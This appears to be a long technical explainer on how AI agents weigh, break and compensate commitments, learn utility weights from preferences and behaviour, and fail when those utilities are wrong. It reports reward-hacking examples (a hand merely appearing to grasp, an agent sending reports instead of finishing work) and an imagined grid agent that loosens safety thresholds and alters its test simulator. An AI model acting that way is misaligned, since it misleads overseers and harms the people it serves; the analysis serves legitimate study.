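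Frequent breaches can also make an agent's promises less valuable. In *Enacting Protocols by Commitment Concession* (Yolum and Singh, 2007), a creditor values a promise no more than the promised deed, and the difference can reflect how much the creditor trusts the debtor. If a breach earns an agent 2 after compensation, but each of its next ten customers pays 1 less for its promises, the agent loses 8 overall. Creditors who are sure of full compensation have no reason to pay less, but an agent that calculates its own compensation has a reason to underestimate what it owes, so creditors would probably want somebody else to check.

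Another dispute is about what the agent promised. *A Critique of the Efficient Performance Hypothesis* distinguishes a promise to do something from a promise to do it or pay a sum of money. Paying is one way to keep the second kind of promise, but at best it compensates for breaking the first. Markovits and Schwartz, in *The Myth of Efficient Breach*, defend compensation based on what the promisee expected to receive, and claim that their account is consistent with the morality of promising. Klass, in *To Perform or Pay Damages*, describes their case as a mix of arguments about interpretation, morality and the parties' interests. A designer can avoid much of the dispute over interpretation by making the agent state which kind of promise it is offering. If the agent says only that it will deliver on Friday, the customer can reasonably expect a delivery and not a refund.

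The creditor could also have the right to choose between performance and compensation, as the legal scholar Alan Schwartz proposed. In the case with offers of 80 and 60, the supplier would then have to buy its release, and any price between 7.5 and 27.5 would benefit both sides. The same job would go undone, but the customer would share the gain. Asking for release seems the better default for an agent that can reach its creditor quickly, because the creditor can refuse if money won't cover the loss. Paying without asking makes more sense when there is no time to negotiate or the contract already sets a price.

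### What the agent owes after a breach

Breaking a commitment can create new obligations, such as a duty to apologise, repair the damage or pay compensation. Logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations, and Ross's duty to make up for a missed appointment is one. A theory that describes only what a perfect agent would do does not easily account for them, because a perfect agent would never incur them. Using weights avoids this problem because they also rank imperfect outcomes.

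Suppose that if the agent breaks A, it should spend an hour making the customer's site safe. Let R mean that it does this. The designer keeps the soft clause "A" with its weight of 10 and adds another, "A or R", with a weight of 4. Three of the possible plans are:

| Plan | Hours | Weight broken |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | 10 | 8 + 7 = 15 |
| B, D and R | 9 | 10 + 7 = 17 |
| B and C | 10 | 10 + 4 + 4 = 18 |

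The agent should now keep A and D, although B and C were the best choice before it had to consider the repair. If it has already spent five hours on B, it can no longer finish A. It should then spend the remaining time on D and R, which are worth 8 together, rather than on C, which is worth 7.

It would be a mistake to give the agent a reward of 4 for each repair instead. The agent could earn that reward only by breaking A first, so it would lose 6 instead of 10 if it broke A and then made the repair. With the clause "A or R", it gains nothing by causing damage and then repairing it.

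The clauses also show the difference between compensating for a breach and keeping a promise to perform or pay. To represent that kind of promise, the designer would remove the clause "A" and keep only "A or P", where P means that the agent pays. An agent that paid would then have violated nothing and would lose only the money.

A warning is most useful before the breach, when the agent may not know whether it will fail. Suppose B has a 20% chance of overrunning and leaving no time for C. Failing to warn C's creditor would add 4 to the loss if C fails, while a needless warning would add 0.5 because the creditor might make other arrangements. Staying silent adds an expected loss of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and warning adds at most 0.5, so the agent should warn the creditor before it starts.

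### Whose release language models accept

An agent that shares a chat channel with a team also has to work out whether the person cancelling a promise has the right to do so. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, call this right "standing". The creditor has standing, and so does anyone the creditor has named to decide or anyone the operator's policy authorises. A manager doesn't have standing just because they outrank the creditor.

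In the tests, a team member (the creditor) asks an assistant to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room once the agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do it. Later, the creditor cancels the request, or a colleague says that she has cancelled it or that the task is impossible. After more messages, an automatic notice announces that the condition holds. If the creditor cancelled the request herself, the assistant should drop the task. If a colleague reported the cancellation, it should ask her. If a colleague claimed that the task is impossible, it should check.

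Wei and colleagues combined 15 versions of the cancellation with eight kinds of task, two lengths of delay, three wordings and two policies, for 1,440 episodes. One policy had no rule about cancelling. Under the other, only the requester or someone they name may cancel, and the assistant should check any other cancellation with the requester. The results come from the 1,080 episodes not used to develop the test. Each pair of numbers shows the percentage without the explicit policy, then with it.

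| Model | Carried out a released promise | Dropped a promise without asking, after a message from someone without standing | Dropped a promise nobody had cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 / 62 | 18 / 13 | 8 / 6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53 / 43 | 19 / 5 | 8 / 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 / 25 | 61 / 56 | 64 / 67 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 / 8 | 64 / 21 | 31 / 25 |
| gpt-6-luna | 21 / 49 | 58 / 24 | 36 / 28 |
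| gpt-6.1-sol | 0 / 0 | 28 / 1 | 17 / 17 |

Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma often acknowledged a cancellation and then did the task anyway a few turns later. Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol rarely did this, but without the policy they dropped the promise after a colleague's direct cancellation in 89% and 83% of runs, respectively. Llama's figures mostly reflect forgetting, since it dropped promises about as often when nobody had cancelled. All of gpt-6.1-sol's drops in the last column came from a flawed task that required an announcement but didn't include its text.

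Agents without the policy may be reasonable in dropping some promises, because in many teams a colleague can speak for the group. Wei and colleagues therefore exclude managers' direct and implied cancellations from the no-policy figures. But an agent can ask the creditor in a single message, so dropping the promise without asking is hard to defend.

Most of the models also let the wrong person restore a promise. When the creditor cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead after all, five of the six models went ahead in 67% to 100% of runs without the policy, while gpt-6.1-sol did so in 8%. When someone the creditor had named cancelled a task, the models told the creditor in at most 19% of runs without the policy. With the policy, the rate ranged from 16% for Qwen3.5-9B to 88% for gpt-6.1-sol.

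To find the causes, Wei and colleagues varied the information they gave the models. Telling them who was owed each promise reduced wrongful drops in most models, but it raised the rate at which Gemma carried out released promises from 53% to 74%, because the list still showed those promises as open. Adding a line that recorded the release lowered the rate to 32%. Letting Gemma reason before answering cut it from 53% to 9%, but also made Gemma more willing to drop promises on anyone's word.

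Wei and colleagues then had five of the models keep their own ledger of promises. With the ledger but not the policy, the rate at which Gemma carried out released promises fell to 4%, but the five models wrongly recorded a release in 42% to 85% of the runs where someone without standing had spoken. With both the ledger and the policy, gpt-6-luna handled 83% of episodes correctly, up from 49% with the policy alone. The other four models improved by smaller amounts that could be due to chance.

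The conversations were scripted, only the creditor replied, and the assistant always had time to do what it had promised. An agent with too many commitments would have more to gain from accepting a doubtful release, so it might make this mistake more often.

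## Where do the weights come from, and should they be fixed or learned?

Every calculation so far has taken the weights as given. In the ten-hour example, weights of 10, 8, 7 and 4 for A, B, C and D led the agent to keep B and C. Somebody has to choose those numbers, or a program has to learn them from data.

### Writing the weights down

The simplest source of weights is the designer's judgement. Only the ratios matter, since doubling all four weights wouldn't change any choice. But they may need to be accurate. The agent should switch to A and D if A's weight is above 11 or D's is above 5, so a designer who can't say whether A deserves 10 or 12 doesn't yet know which promises the agent should break. It makes sense to try nearby weights before relying on a plan. If the plan stays the same, the weights are precise enough.

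A contract can supply the weights instead. If the agent owes 10 for breaking A and 4 for breaking D, it can use those penalties, which both sides agreed to, as its weights. But a penalty partly reflects bargaining power. A large customer might insist on a penalty of 50 for a late delivery, while a small shop that would suffer just as much accepts 5. An agent that used only penalties as weights would drop the small shop's delivery first.

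For some commitments, the designer may not want to set a weight. Preece and colleagues allow "must-complete" labels, which turn a soft constraint into a hard one. These labels can conflict, though, as they would if both A and B had one.

### Asking about trade-offs

The designer can also ask the principal questions and work out the weights from her answers. A ranking isn't enough, because different weights can fit the same ranking and lead to different choices. Suppose she ranks her commitments A, B, C, D, from most to least important, and the agent can keep either A and D or B and C. If the weights are 10, 8, 7 and 4, the agent should keep B and C, worth 15, rather than A and D, worth 14. The weights 10, 5, 4 and 3 fit the ranking too, but with them the agent should keep A and D, worth 13, rather than B and C, worth 9.

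Questions about chances can show how large the differences are. The designer might ask herself whether she would prefer the agent to keep C for certain or to have a 60% chance of keeping A. With the original weights, the gamble is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so she should choose C. At 80% it is worth 8, so she should choose the gamble. If she switches at 70%, C's weight is 70% of A's, and similar questions would place B and D on the same scale. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) notes that choices between gambles determine a utility function except for its zero point and its unit.

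This assumes the principal judges gambles by their average result. A cautious person might prefer C for certain until the chance of A reached 85%, which would make C look more important to her than it is.

When outcomes involve amounts, the questions can vary the amounts. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, built a program that generates questions about imagined outcomes, so nobody has to run the agent to collect examples. For pandemic rules, a question might compare few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown with more cases under looser rules. The two outcomes differ in at most two features, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect to make the questions easier to answer. One version finds the weights consistent with the answers so far, then asks about the pair of outcomes for which those weights give the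 most conflicting rankings.

They tested it on pandemic rules, insulin doses and highway driving. As a baseline, they asked a language model to write the scoring rule directly. Even with an extremely detailed description of the intended rule, the result was often no closer to that rule than with no description. The rules learned from comparisons were much closer. So a clear description of somebody's priorities doesn't guarantee good weights, at least when a language model chooses them. However, the answers to the questions came from the intended rule itself or from a language model rather than from people, so it is still unclear how well people would handle them.

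### Learning from comparisons

People's answers aren't perfectly consistent. The standard way to allow for this is the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to train language models on human preferences. The chance that a person says she prefers option 1 to option 2 is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U₁ − U₂)))

Here U₁ and U₂ are the utilities of the two options, and β measures how consistent her answers are. This is a logistic function of the difference in utility. It equals 50% when the options are equally good and approaches 100% as option 1 gets better. On a unit scale, where β = 1, the model gives these results:

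| Comparison | Difference in weight | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| B and C against A and D | 1 | 73% |
| B and C against B and D | 3 | 95% |
| B and C against C and D | 4 | 98% |

A program learns the weights by finding the values that make the recorded answers most probable. If the principal prefers B and C to A and D in 73 of 100 answers, the estimated difference is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Even if all 100 answers were independent, the 95% range for the difference would run from about 0.6 to 1.5.

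Skalse and colleagues point out that someone who makes this kind of mistake reveals more than someone who never makes any, because the frequency of her mistakes shows how close the options are. If she chose B and C every time, the program would learn that they are better but not by how much. The extra information depends on her mistakes following the formula exactly and on her answering each question many times. A real person would probably remember her first answer and repeat it, which would lead the program to overestimate the strength of her preference.

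### Learning from past choices

The principal may have spent years choosing between commitments herself. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a utility function from such choices by searching for the one that best explains them.

Suppose she always makes the best choice, and the record shows that she kept B and C when she could have kept A and D. This shows only that B and C together outweigh A and D, not that B outweighs A. If B, C and D have weights of 8, 7 and 4, A could have any weight below 11, so it could still outweigh B.

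A program can again learn more if she occasionally makes mistakes. Suppose she always keeps one of the four pairs that fit into ten hours, and chooses each with a probability proportional to e raised to its total weight. She keeps B and C in about 70% of weeks, A and D in 26%, B and D in 3%, and C and D in 1%. The program can work out from these frequencies that A weighs 6 more than D, B weighs 4 more than D, and C weighs 3 more than D.

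It can't work out D's own weight, because adding 100 to all four weights would add 200 to every pair and leave the frequencies unchanged. Subtracting 4 from each, which gives 6, 4, 3 and 0, would leave them unchanged too.

With ten hours this ambiguity is harmless, because B and C are the best pair either way. But an agent with 13 hours could keep B, C and D. With the original weights, these three are worth 19 and the best alternative, A and B, is worth 18. With weights of 6, 4, 3 and 0, the three are worth 7 and A and B are worth 10. An agent that had learned only from ten-hour weeks, however many, would not know which set to keep when it had 13 hours.

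An agent can't learn a commitment's weight from past choices if the commitment was never at risk. Suppose the principal also files a safety report every January, when she has nothing else to do. Her record would look the same whether the report had a weight of 1 or 1,000. If the agent ever faces a busy January, it can't infer from her past choices whether to file the report.

### Learning constraints from labelled plans

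Some records include rejected plans as well as accepted ones. *Learning MAX-SAT from Contextual Examples for Combinatorial Optimisation* (Kumar, Kolb and colleagues, 2022) uses such records to learn hard constraints and the weights of soft ones together. This is difficult because a plan can be bad for two reasons. If a record marks B and C as a good plan and A and D as a bad one, there might be a rule against doing A and D in the same week, or A and D might be worth less than B and C.

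The record from a different week can settle the question. If B's customer cancels and the pair A and D is then recorded as good, no rule forbids that pair. Kumar and colleagues call such temporary circumstances the context, and their method requires the context of every example. If nobody had noted the cancellation, a program might infer that the principal now preferred A and D to B and C.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with enough examples from sufficiently representative contexts, the learned constraints also produce good plans in new contexts. Their experiments recovered the constraints of both artificial and benchmark problems. The faster of their two programs isn't guaranteed to find the best fit, but in the experiments it did as well as the exact one. Both programs select from a list of candidate constraints, so somebody still has to come up with the candidates.

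Examples may also reveal little about where a limit lies, as when a driver never comes near it. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) therefore chooses the start and goal of each new demonstration to reduce uncertainty about the constraints.

If the examples come from several people, those people may share limits but not priorities. Three dispatchers might all respect the legal limit on driving hours while each puts different customers first. Averaging them could produce priorities that none of them holds. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) instead estimates the shared constraints and a separate set of weights for each type of person, without knowing in advance who belongs to which type. It repeatedly estimates how likely each demonstration is to come from each type, then adjusts that type's weights to fit.

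### What behaviour can identify

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out what unlimited data would reveal under three common models of a person:

- An optimal person always takes one of the best available actions.
- A Boltzmann-rational person usually takes good actions but sometimes takes worse ones, with probabilities that follow the exponential rule used above.
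- A person who maximises causal entropy seeks reward but also keeps her behaviour varied, which favours plans that tolerate mistakes. She might take a direct train over a slightly faster route with several connections.

If the person is Boltzmann-rational or maximises causal entropy, the agent can infer from her behaviour how she would rank every policy in that environment. If she is optimal, it can infer the best policies but usually not how the rest compare. In all three cases the agent learns enough to act well if the model is right and the environment stays the same.

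Skalse and Abate prove that no such guarantee holds in a new environment, even one that differs only slightly. Suppose again that B has a 20% chance of taking seven hours instead of five, and that the principal values finishing B at 8 however long it takes. She would behave the same way if she valued it at 10 when it took five hours and at 0 when it took seven, because 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. If B later starts to overrun half the time, it is still worth 8 on the first set of values but only 5 on the second. An agent that could keep only B or C would then choose differently depending on which set it had learned.

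More extreme values make the average sensitive to small changes in the chance of an overrun. Values of 1,000 for finishing B in five hours and −3,960 for finishing it in seven also average 8 when that chance is 20%. If it rises to 21%, the average falls to −41.6. A sensible learner would be unlikely to settle on such values, so the proof shows only that large errors are possible. The designer could also rule out these values by assuming that B's value doesn't depend on how long it takes. Skalse and colleagues note that their result on new environments relies on letting rewards depend on what happens after an action.

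Observing the principal in more than one environment can remove much of the ambiguity. In the running example, observing a few 13-hour weeks would be enough to infer D's weight. The principal would choose B, C and D over A and B by a ratio that depends on D's weight minus 3, and this also determines the other three weights.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to choose the environments in which to collect demonstrations. The method first collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then collects more wherever they would add the most new information. In tests, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. It assumes that the designer has already listed the features that matter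 and that the demonstrator behaves roughly as the model predicts.

### When the model of the person is wrong

Nobody behaves exactly like any of these models, so Skalse and Abate ask which errors in the model still let a learner recover the right ranking of policies.

| Assumed model | Errors that still allow the right ranking |
|---|---|
| Optimal | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | A wrong noise level |
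| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong noise level |

A wrong noise level is harmless if it only rescales all the weights equally. For example, if a program assumes that the noise parameter β is 1 when it is really 0.5, it will estimate every difference in utility at half its true size, and the agent will make the same choices. The error matters if the designer mixes learned weights with contract penalties measured in money. It also matters if the designer combines answers from people with different noise levels, because those who answered more consistently would seem to care more.

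The Boltzmann-rational model can be less accurate if the agent needs only the best policy and not the whole ranking. The model then works as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. This is probably the most encouraging of the results, because people might behave this way even when their mistakes don't follow the model's formula.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong probabilities for an action's outcomes. Suppose the principal gives A a weight of 10 and C a weight of 7, and discounts each day's delay by 10%. If she can finish C today or A in four days, A is worth 10 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 6.6 to her now, so she chooses C. A learner that assumes she discounts by only 1% a day will attribute the effect of her impatience to C's weight, and conclude that this weight is at least 96% of A's when it is really 70%.

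Skalse and Abate show that even a tiny error of this kind can lead to a large error in the learned reward. They measure the difference between two rewards by how differently the rewards rank policies, because comparing the numbers directly can mislead. For example, a small rise in D's weight can change the agent's choices, even though doubling every weight does not.

Skalse and Abate also prove that an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour can produce a very large error. But the proof relies on people who are almost indifferent between everything. If one plan is better by only 0.01, a person with β = 1 will choose it 50.25% of the time, and a slight disturbance could make the other plan look better. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such people may be rare.

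Armstrong and Mindermann have shown that a program cannot, in general, learn both a person's preferences and her mistakes from her choices alone, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes. Someone who always chooses the best plan by one set of weights behaves exactly like someone who always chooses the worst plan by the opposite weights. The program therefore needs either an assumption about how people choose or separate data on it.

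Most methods also assume that the person's behaviour doesn't change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning what works. A new manager may break the wrong commitments in her first month because she has misjudged the consequences, and a program that assumes she is experienced would treat those misjudgements as her preferences.

### Should the weights be fixed or learned?

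People can read fixed weights and argue about them. If the agent's published weight for C is 7, C's creditor can object before the agent breaks its promise. After a breach, anyone can check whether the agent followed its own rules. But fixed weights become outdated, as when B's customer comes to depend on the service while B's weight stays at 8. The list also has no entry for an obligation that nobody foresaw.

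Learned weights can cover more cases. A program that has learned how much the length of a delay matters can estimate a weight for a commitment that isn't on any list, and it can revise its estimates as the principal makes new choices. But gaps in its data carry over to its estimates, and its results are harder to check. Even if C's creditor can see that the learned weight is 7, he can't easily contest it, because it came from thousands of comparisons. If the utility function is a neural network, there may be no single weight for him to see.

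Learning also raises the question of whose priorities the agent should follow. The agent owes its commitments to creditors, but the data it learns from usually come from the principal. If she has always let small customers down first, the agent will learn to do the same, and more data from her will reinforce this. Weights taken from a contract are at least based on terms that the creditor accepted.

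Still, a designer who writes down a weight is also estimating, often from less evidence than a program would have. If the designer gives A a weight of 10 and the principal's choices consistently imply 13, one of them needs to explain the difference. So even a designer who prefers fixed weights has a reason to collect data on the principal's choices and compare the weights with it.

Whether a weight should be fixed or learned probably depends on the commitment. People seldom break the promises they consider most important, so their behaviour gives much less evidence of how much those promises matter to them than of how they weigh everyday trade-offs. This favours setting fixed limits for the most serious obligations and learning the weights of the rest.

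Recent hybrids combine fixed rules with learned preferences. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026), people state a safety property in advance, and a robot learns its task and the demonstrator's preferences from examples. The property acts as a potentially infinite set of negative examples, so nobody has to demonstrate dangerous behavior for the robot to learn to avoid it. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025) starts from a written logical formula about what should happen and when, and learns how much each part matters. A person can read the learned weights alongside the formula, which makes them easier to check than a neural network.

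A hybrid still depends on people to set the right limits. An agent that never crosses a limit doesn't see what would happen if it did, so it can't learn from its own experience that the limit is too strict. Someone has to review the limits from time to time, using evidence from elsewhere.

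## What happens when a learned utility is wrong?

Suppose that A's customer had a second supplier, which has gone out of business. Breaking A would now do the customer twice as much harm, so A's true weight is 20. The agent still uses the weight of 10 that it learned from old records. It therefore keeps B and C, worth 15, instead of A and D, worth 24, and its regret is 9.

The agent calculated correctly, since B and C are the best choice for the weights it had, but the weights were wrong. Weights can be wrong in several ways, some much more harmful than others.

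### Five kinds of error

The simplest kind of error is random error. The agent learns from a limited number of noisy answers or choices. If the answers are independent, collecting four times as many roughly halves the typical error. Collecting more of the same data does little or nothing to reduce the other four kinds of error.

If the utility function omits an obligation, the agent in effect gives it a weight of zero. The data may not show that the obligation matters, as with the safety report that the principal files every quiet January.

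A utility function has the wrong form if no choice of numbers would make it right in every situation. Suppose again that A and D belong to the same customer, who leaves if the agent breaks both, causing an extra loss of 3. Keeping A and D is then worth 14, B and C 12, B and D 12, and C and D 11. A program that only adds up the weights of the commitments kept can match all four values by giving A 8.5, B 6.5, and C and D 5.5 each, so data from ten-hour weeks would not reveal the error.

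Now a new three-hour job comes up with a known weight of 5. The program values A and D at 14 and A and the new job at 13.5, so it chooses A and D. But as long as the agent keeps A, breaking D doesn't drive the customer away, so D is worth only its original 4. A and the new job are really worth 15, so the agent loses 1 by choosing A and D.

The program may also have a wrong model of the people who gave the data. People can only judge what they see. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions a robotic hand that learned from human feedback only to look as if it was grasping a ball. People also approve of things that are only a means to what they want. Suppose customers like progress reports because a report usually means the work will get done. If the program learns a weight of 0.5 for each report, and a report takes 15 minutes, the agent can send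 40 of them in ten hours and score 20. B and C would score only 15, so the agent sends reports and finishes nothing.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves a similar result for a simple model in which an agent can pursue a goal worth M or stay at an intermediate stage on the way to it. Reaching the goal commits the agent to a very long stretch without reward. If the learned utility assigns even M/20 to each step at the intermediate stage, the agent earns more on average by staying there forever.

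Finally, circumstances can change, as they did for A's customer, and the agent may cause the change itself. Gao and his co-authors give the example of a program that learns a utility from data in which longer answers are always better. A language model that optimises this utility will write answers longer than any in the data, past the point where extra length helps. They had seen very long answers in other experiments, even when people would have preferred short ones.

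People who write down a utility function can make most of these mistakes too. They can forget an obligation, add up weights that interact, or leave the numbers unchanged when the world changes. Their guesses also vary, so a designer might give A a weight of 9 one day and 12 the next. A wrong model of people is mainly a problem for learning, because a designer who writes down her own priorities doesn't have to infer them from behaviour.

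### How much a wrong weight can cost

If the list of obligations is complete and the weights do add up, small errors cause only small losses. Let wᵢ be the true weight of commitment i and ŵᵢ its learned weight, and suppose that no learned weight is off by more than e. Let S be the set that the agent chooses and T the set that is truly best. Commitments that are in both sets cancel out, so

regret = (sum of wᵢ for commitments only in T) − (sum of wᵢ for commitments only in S).

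Each commitment that is only in T is truly worth at most ŵᵢ + e, and each one that is only in S is worth at least ŵᵢ − e. If n commitments are in one set but not the other, then

regret ≤ (learned total of T − learned total of S) + e × n.

The agent chose S because no other set had a higher learned total, so the part in brackets can't be positive. Therefore

regret ≤ e × n.

B and C differ from A and D on four commitments, so if every weight is accurate to within 1, the errors can change the difference between the two totals by at most 4. B and C lead by 1 on the learned weights, so choosing them can lose at most 3. The loss is 3 if the true weights are 11 for A, 5 for D, 7 for B and 6 for C. If every weight is accurate to within 0.25, B and C must be the best choice, because the errors can add up to at most 1, which is their lead.

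When A's true weight is 20, e is 10 and the bound is 40, far above the actual regret of 9. The bound allows for errors of 10 in all four weights, but only A's is wrong. The regret equals that error of 10 minus the lead of 1.

Some errors don't matter. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is too high by the same amount for every option still ranks the options correctly. This applies to errors in the totals for whole plans. Adding the same amount to each commitment's weight could change the choice between a plan with two commitments and a plan with three, because the larger plan's total rises more.

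### When the bound is little comfort

The bound is useful only if somebody knows how large e is, and nobody can know how large the error is for an obligation they have overlooked. Suppose the agent also owes a safety report that takes two hours and has a true weight of 12, but its utility function omits the report. Its best plan would be to keep B and D and file the report, which takes ten hours and is worth 24. Instead it keeps B and C, which are worth 15, so its regret is 9. A designer who had checked the four listed weights to within 1 would have expected regret of at most 4. The bound still holds with e = 12, but she would have to know about the report to calculate that bound.

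The bound also weakens as the number of commitments grows. If two plans differ on 200 commitments and each weight could be off by 1, the regret could reach 200. Independent errors would mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about √200 ≈ 14 in the comparison. But errors with a common cause, such as data that undervalue every small customer, are all in the same direction, so they add up.

Many learned utilities score each outcome directly, without a list of weights. The same argument then shows that regret is at most 2e, where e is the largest error for any outcome the agent could choose. Developers usually measure the average error on a sample, which can be tiny even when the largest error is huge. For example, a learned utility might score a million plans whose true values range from 0 to 10, and be exactly right about all of them except one worthless plan, which it scores at 100. Its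 average error is only 0.0001, but the agent picks the worthless plan and has a regret of 10.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same problem in language models. A reward model, which is a learned utility for a language model's answers, may be accurate on average over the comparisons people made. But when developers train the language model to score highly, it moves towards answers whose scores are too high. Testing the reward model on more comparisons of the same kind won't reveal this, because those comparisons contain few of the answers the trained model will produce.

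A reward model that ranks every answer correctly can still give poor results when used to train a language model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training can be arbitrarily slow when such a reward model gives the answers nearly equal scores.

### The optimiser's curse

Random error can also do some harm. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that an agent that always picks the option with the highest estimated utility should expect to get less than it estimated, even if its estimates are right on average.

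Suppose several options are equally good, and the agent's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error. The agent has probably overrated the option with the highest estimate. The table shows by how much on average, in standard deviations of the error.

| Number of options | Average overestimate of the chosen option |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

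*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that also covers options whose true values differ. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. So the agent overrates its choice by at least as much as it overrates the truly best option. It overrates the truly best option by zero on average, so it must overrate its choice by at least zero on average.

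In the table, the agent loses nothing by its choice, because all the options are equally good, but it loses if it then acts on the inflated estimate. An agent that picks the best-looking of 100 equal plans, with errors that have a standard deviation of 2, will expect about 5 points more than it gets. It might then give up 4 points to get equipment the plan needs, when having no plan would have been better.

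The overestimate shrinks when one option clearly stands out. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time and overrates its choice by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. The 2006 article gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. At a spacing of three standard deviations, the agent is right 98% of the time and the average overestimate falls to 0.07. Errors that the options share also matter less. If an agent overrates every plan by the same amount because it is too optimistic about its working speed, choosing the highest-rated plan doesn't add to that error.

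The curse can lead to bad choices when the agent knows some options better than others. Suppose the agent knows that one plan is worth 1. Ten other plans are worth 0, but the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of 1. The chance that at least one worthless plan looks better than the good one is 82%. That chance is 29% with only two worthless plans and almost 100% with a hundred. So giving an agent more options that it understands poorly can make its choices worse.

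In a simpler case, searching harder still helps. Gao and colleagues show that if true values and errors are independent and both follow normal distributions, the true gain is a fixed share of the apparent gain:

share = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors).

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. The agent always gets less than it expects, but an option with a higher learned score is still better on average. If true value starts to fall while the learned score keeps rising, something other than this kind of random error must be involved.

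### What happens to things the utility leaves out

An omission can have this effect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study an agent whose utility function covers only some of the things its principal values. Their model makes these assumptions:

- The principal always prefers more of each thing she values.
- All of these things draw on a shared limit, so at the limit the agent can increase one only by reducing another.
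- Each has a minimum level.
- The agent's utility rises with everything it includes, and it leaves out at least one thing.
- The agent keeps going until it has done as well as possible by its own utility.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, everything the utility omits ends up at its minimum. If anything omitted were above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources for something its utility includes, and score higher.

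Suppose an agent must split 10 units between x and y, and the true value is √x + √y. The best split is 5 and 5, worth about 4.47. An agent whose utility includes only x puts all 10 units into x and gets √10 ≈ 3.16, so its regret is about 1.31. If its utility had included y at half the proper weight, it would have chosen 8 and 2, worth about 4.24, and its regret would have been about 0.23. In this example, omitting y causes nearly six times as much regret as halving its weight.

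Reducing something to its minimum isn't always a mistake. If the true value were 3x + y, putting everything into x would be right even for an agent that knew about y. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the outcome "may not even be suboptimal".

They also show that, loosely, two conditions must hold for the loss to have no limit. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something either impossible or bad, and the lowest possible level of something the learned utility omits must be low enough. In the example with square roots, y can't go below zero, so the regret can't exceed 1.31. But suppose y can go negative, like a bank balance, and the agent can keep borrowing against it to increase x. If each further unit of debt hurts more than another unit of x helps, the true value can fall without limit.

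The main example is a system that recommends content. The true value is the sum of advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. None of these four numbers can be negative, and because users' attention is limited, their squares can add up to at most 100. The best choice is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement ends up with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.14.

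Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start their system with high diversity and well-being but too little revenue and engagement, so the true value rises at first. It later falls below its starting point. A principal who checked early would have thought the utility was working.

The agent with ten hours has a similar problem. If it had kept only B and D, it would have had two spare hours that could have gone to the forgotten safety report. Instead it found the plan that fills all ten hours, which leaves no time for anything off its list. Leaving the report out of the utility would have done no harm if the report needed none of the agent's time. The theorem is about omitted items that compete with the listed ones for a shared resource, such as the time of an agent with too many commitments.

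### How much information a safe utility needs

A designer could try to prevent omissions by telling the agent more about what she wants. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how much she would have to tell a very capable agent. The results apply to any fixed utility that scores only outcomes, whether people wrote it or a program learned it.

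An imagined agent that runs the software for an energy grid illustrates the danger of a wrong learned utility. Its utility rewards it for few outages and for passing tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. A less capable agent would be safer, because it couldn't get such changes accepted.

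In the simplest version of their model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and only a few outcomes are within the agent's reach. The designer doesn't know which ones these will be, so she has to say enough to cover many possibilities. The information she needs to provide is at least

(1/p) × D bits,

where p is the chance that a given outcome turns out to be within reach. D is larger when safe outcomes are rarer and when the designer wants the agent to be safe more often.

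Suppose 1 outcome in 100 is safe, each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being within reach, and the agent should reach a safe outcome at least half the time. D is then about 2.3, so the designer must provide at least 2.3 million bits. A person's answer to one comparison supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, which is difficult but possible. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far more than anyone could provide, because each outcome is a whole history of events and a single one might take terabytes to describe.

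The bound assumes that learning whether one outcome is safe reveals nothing about any other. Human preferences are more regular, since someone who wants to avoid a blackout on Monday also wants to avoid one on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes and argue that such regularities are unlikely to help enough, but they leave a fuller treatment to later work. The result is probably less worrying the better an agent can generalise from what people tell it. In the same model, an agent that optimises an imperfect utility only moderately can do better than one that acts without any information.

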